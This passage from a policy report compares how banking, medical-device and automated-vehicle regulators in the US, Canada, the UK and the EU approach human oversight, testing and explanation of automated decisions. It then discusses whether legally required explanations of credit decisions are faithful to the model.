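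Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sections on documentation, human control and testing. Before using an agent, a bank may record its purpose, the data it can access, the actions it is allowed to take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. A person may approve each action beforehand or monitor the agent with a "practical ability to intervene", depending on the possible harm and whether it is reversible. Testing may be more rigorous and more independent for more important uses. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

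This is sensible advice, and "practical ability" is a better standard than the nominal right to override in many oversight policies. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and nearly every suggestion is something a bank "may" do. Explainability is one of many factors in rating a system's risk, so an examiner could accept an opaque system with good controls. The bank would still have to give specific reasons to a borrower it refused, because the framework does not change the bank's legal obligations.

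A guideline from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator asks banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and match their checks to the rating. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, without the American exception for generative and agentic systems.

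Since 2024, the Bank of England has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to follow a set of model-risk principles, including independent validation. A separate British regime makes named senior managers personally accountable for parts of the business. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

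Their doubts fit the evidence that reviewers often follow bad advice and override good advice. A senior manager can also do things a reviewer cannot, such as paying for better tests or withdrawing the system. Accountability gives someone a reason to prevent failures, but that person still depends on the same testing and monitoring as everyone else to learn which failures to expect.

### Medical devices and automated vehicles

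Under a 2016 American law, the FDA does not regulate certain software that advises clinicians as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the software's reasons will catch its errors, but in the JAMA experiment they mostly did not, even when heat maps pointed to the problem.

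For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA concentrates on testing. Since a device's performance can change when its developer retrains it, the agency lets developers submit a plan that describes future changes and how each will be tested. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Hospitals still have to predict how the updated version will behave with their own patients.

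Rules for automated vehicles rarely give passengers or pedestrians a right to an explanation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety regulator collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls. States can restrict where the cars drive, as California did with Waymo. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules.

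Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it is harder to test because data on careful and competent drivers is lacking. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

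### Whether a lawful explanation is a good one

Górski thinks technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but the customer learns nothing useful. A loan applicant might be told that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal, but not why a lender is allowed to count age against anyone. Górski would therefore interpret the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. The idea draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it.

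A justification would give the applicant reasons to dispute, but staff can write a convincing one without knowing what the model did, as allegedly happened at Earnest. Górski also asks for the technical explanation, which in principle avoids this problem, provided somebody checks the explanation.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is more critical of the technical part. It argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. It also repeats a 2017 criticism by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that rights to explanation are weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful. That criticism is harder to maintain in Europe since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Regulation B's commentary likewise requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it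 actually considered or scored.

Both systems lack an agreed test of faithfulness. A supervisor could test counterfactual explanations by applying the suggested changes to a few hundred refused applications and checking that the model approves them all. Ranked reasons are harder to test, because correcting the main one may not be enough to change the decision, as in the example with 60 points. The supervisor would first have to decide which comparison the ranking represents.

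Even a faithful explanation may not help someone prove that a decision was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed for counterfactuals and LIME. They want lenders to let applicants try a limited set of other inputs on the model. They also argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to evidence that could overturn a decision. The CJEU only suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, so a right to query the model would go well beyond what the court required.

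Defenders of the existing rules can reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the whole model. Someone who sees which data a company used may spot a decisive error, such as another person's debt in the file. Finding such errors requires a complete list of the data, but the ranking hardly matters. The European right is therefore more useful for this than an American notice with four reasons, although Americans refused because of a credit report can also get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

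The dispute is easiest to resolve when the model is readable. A lender that uses a points table could send each refused applicant their points for each item and the pass mark. That explanation would be faithful and easy to check, and the CJEU's objection to complex formulas would hardly apply to a table with a dozen rows. But applicants could pool their points and reconstruct the model, so the lender might still claim it as a trade secret. An authority would then have to decide the claim without criteria from the Court.
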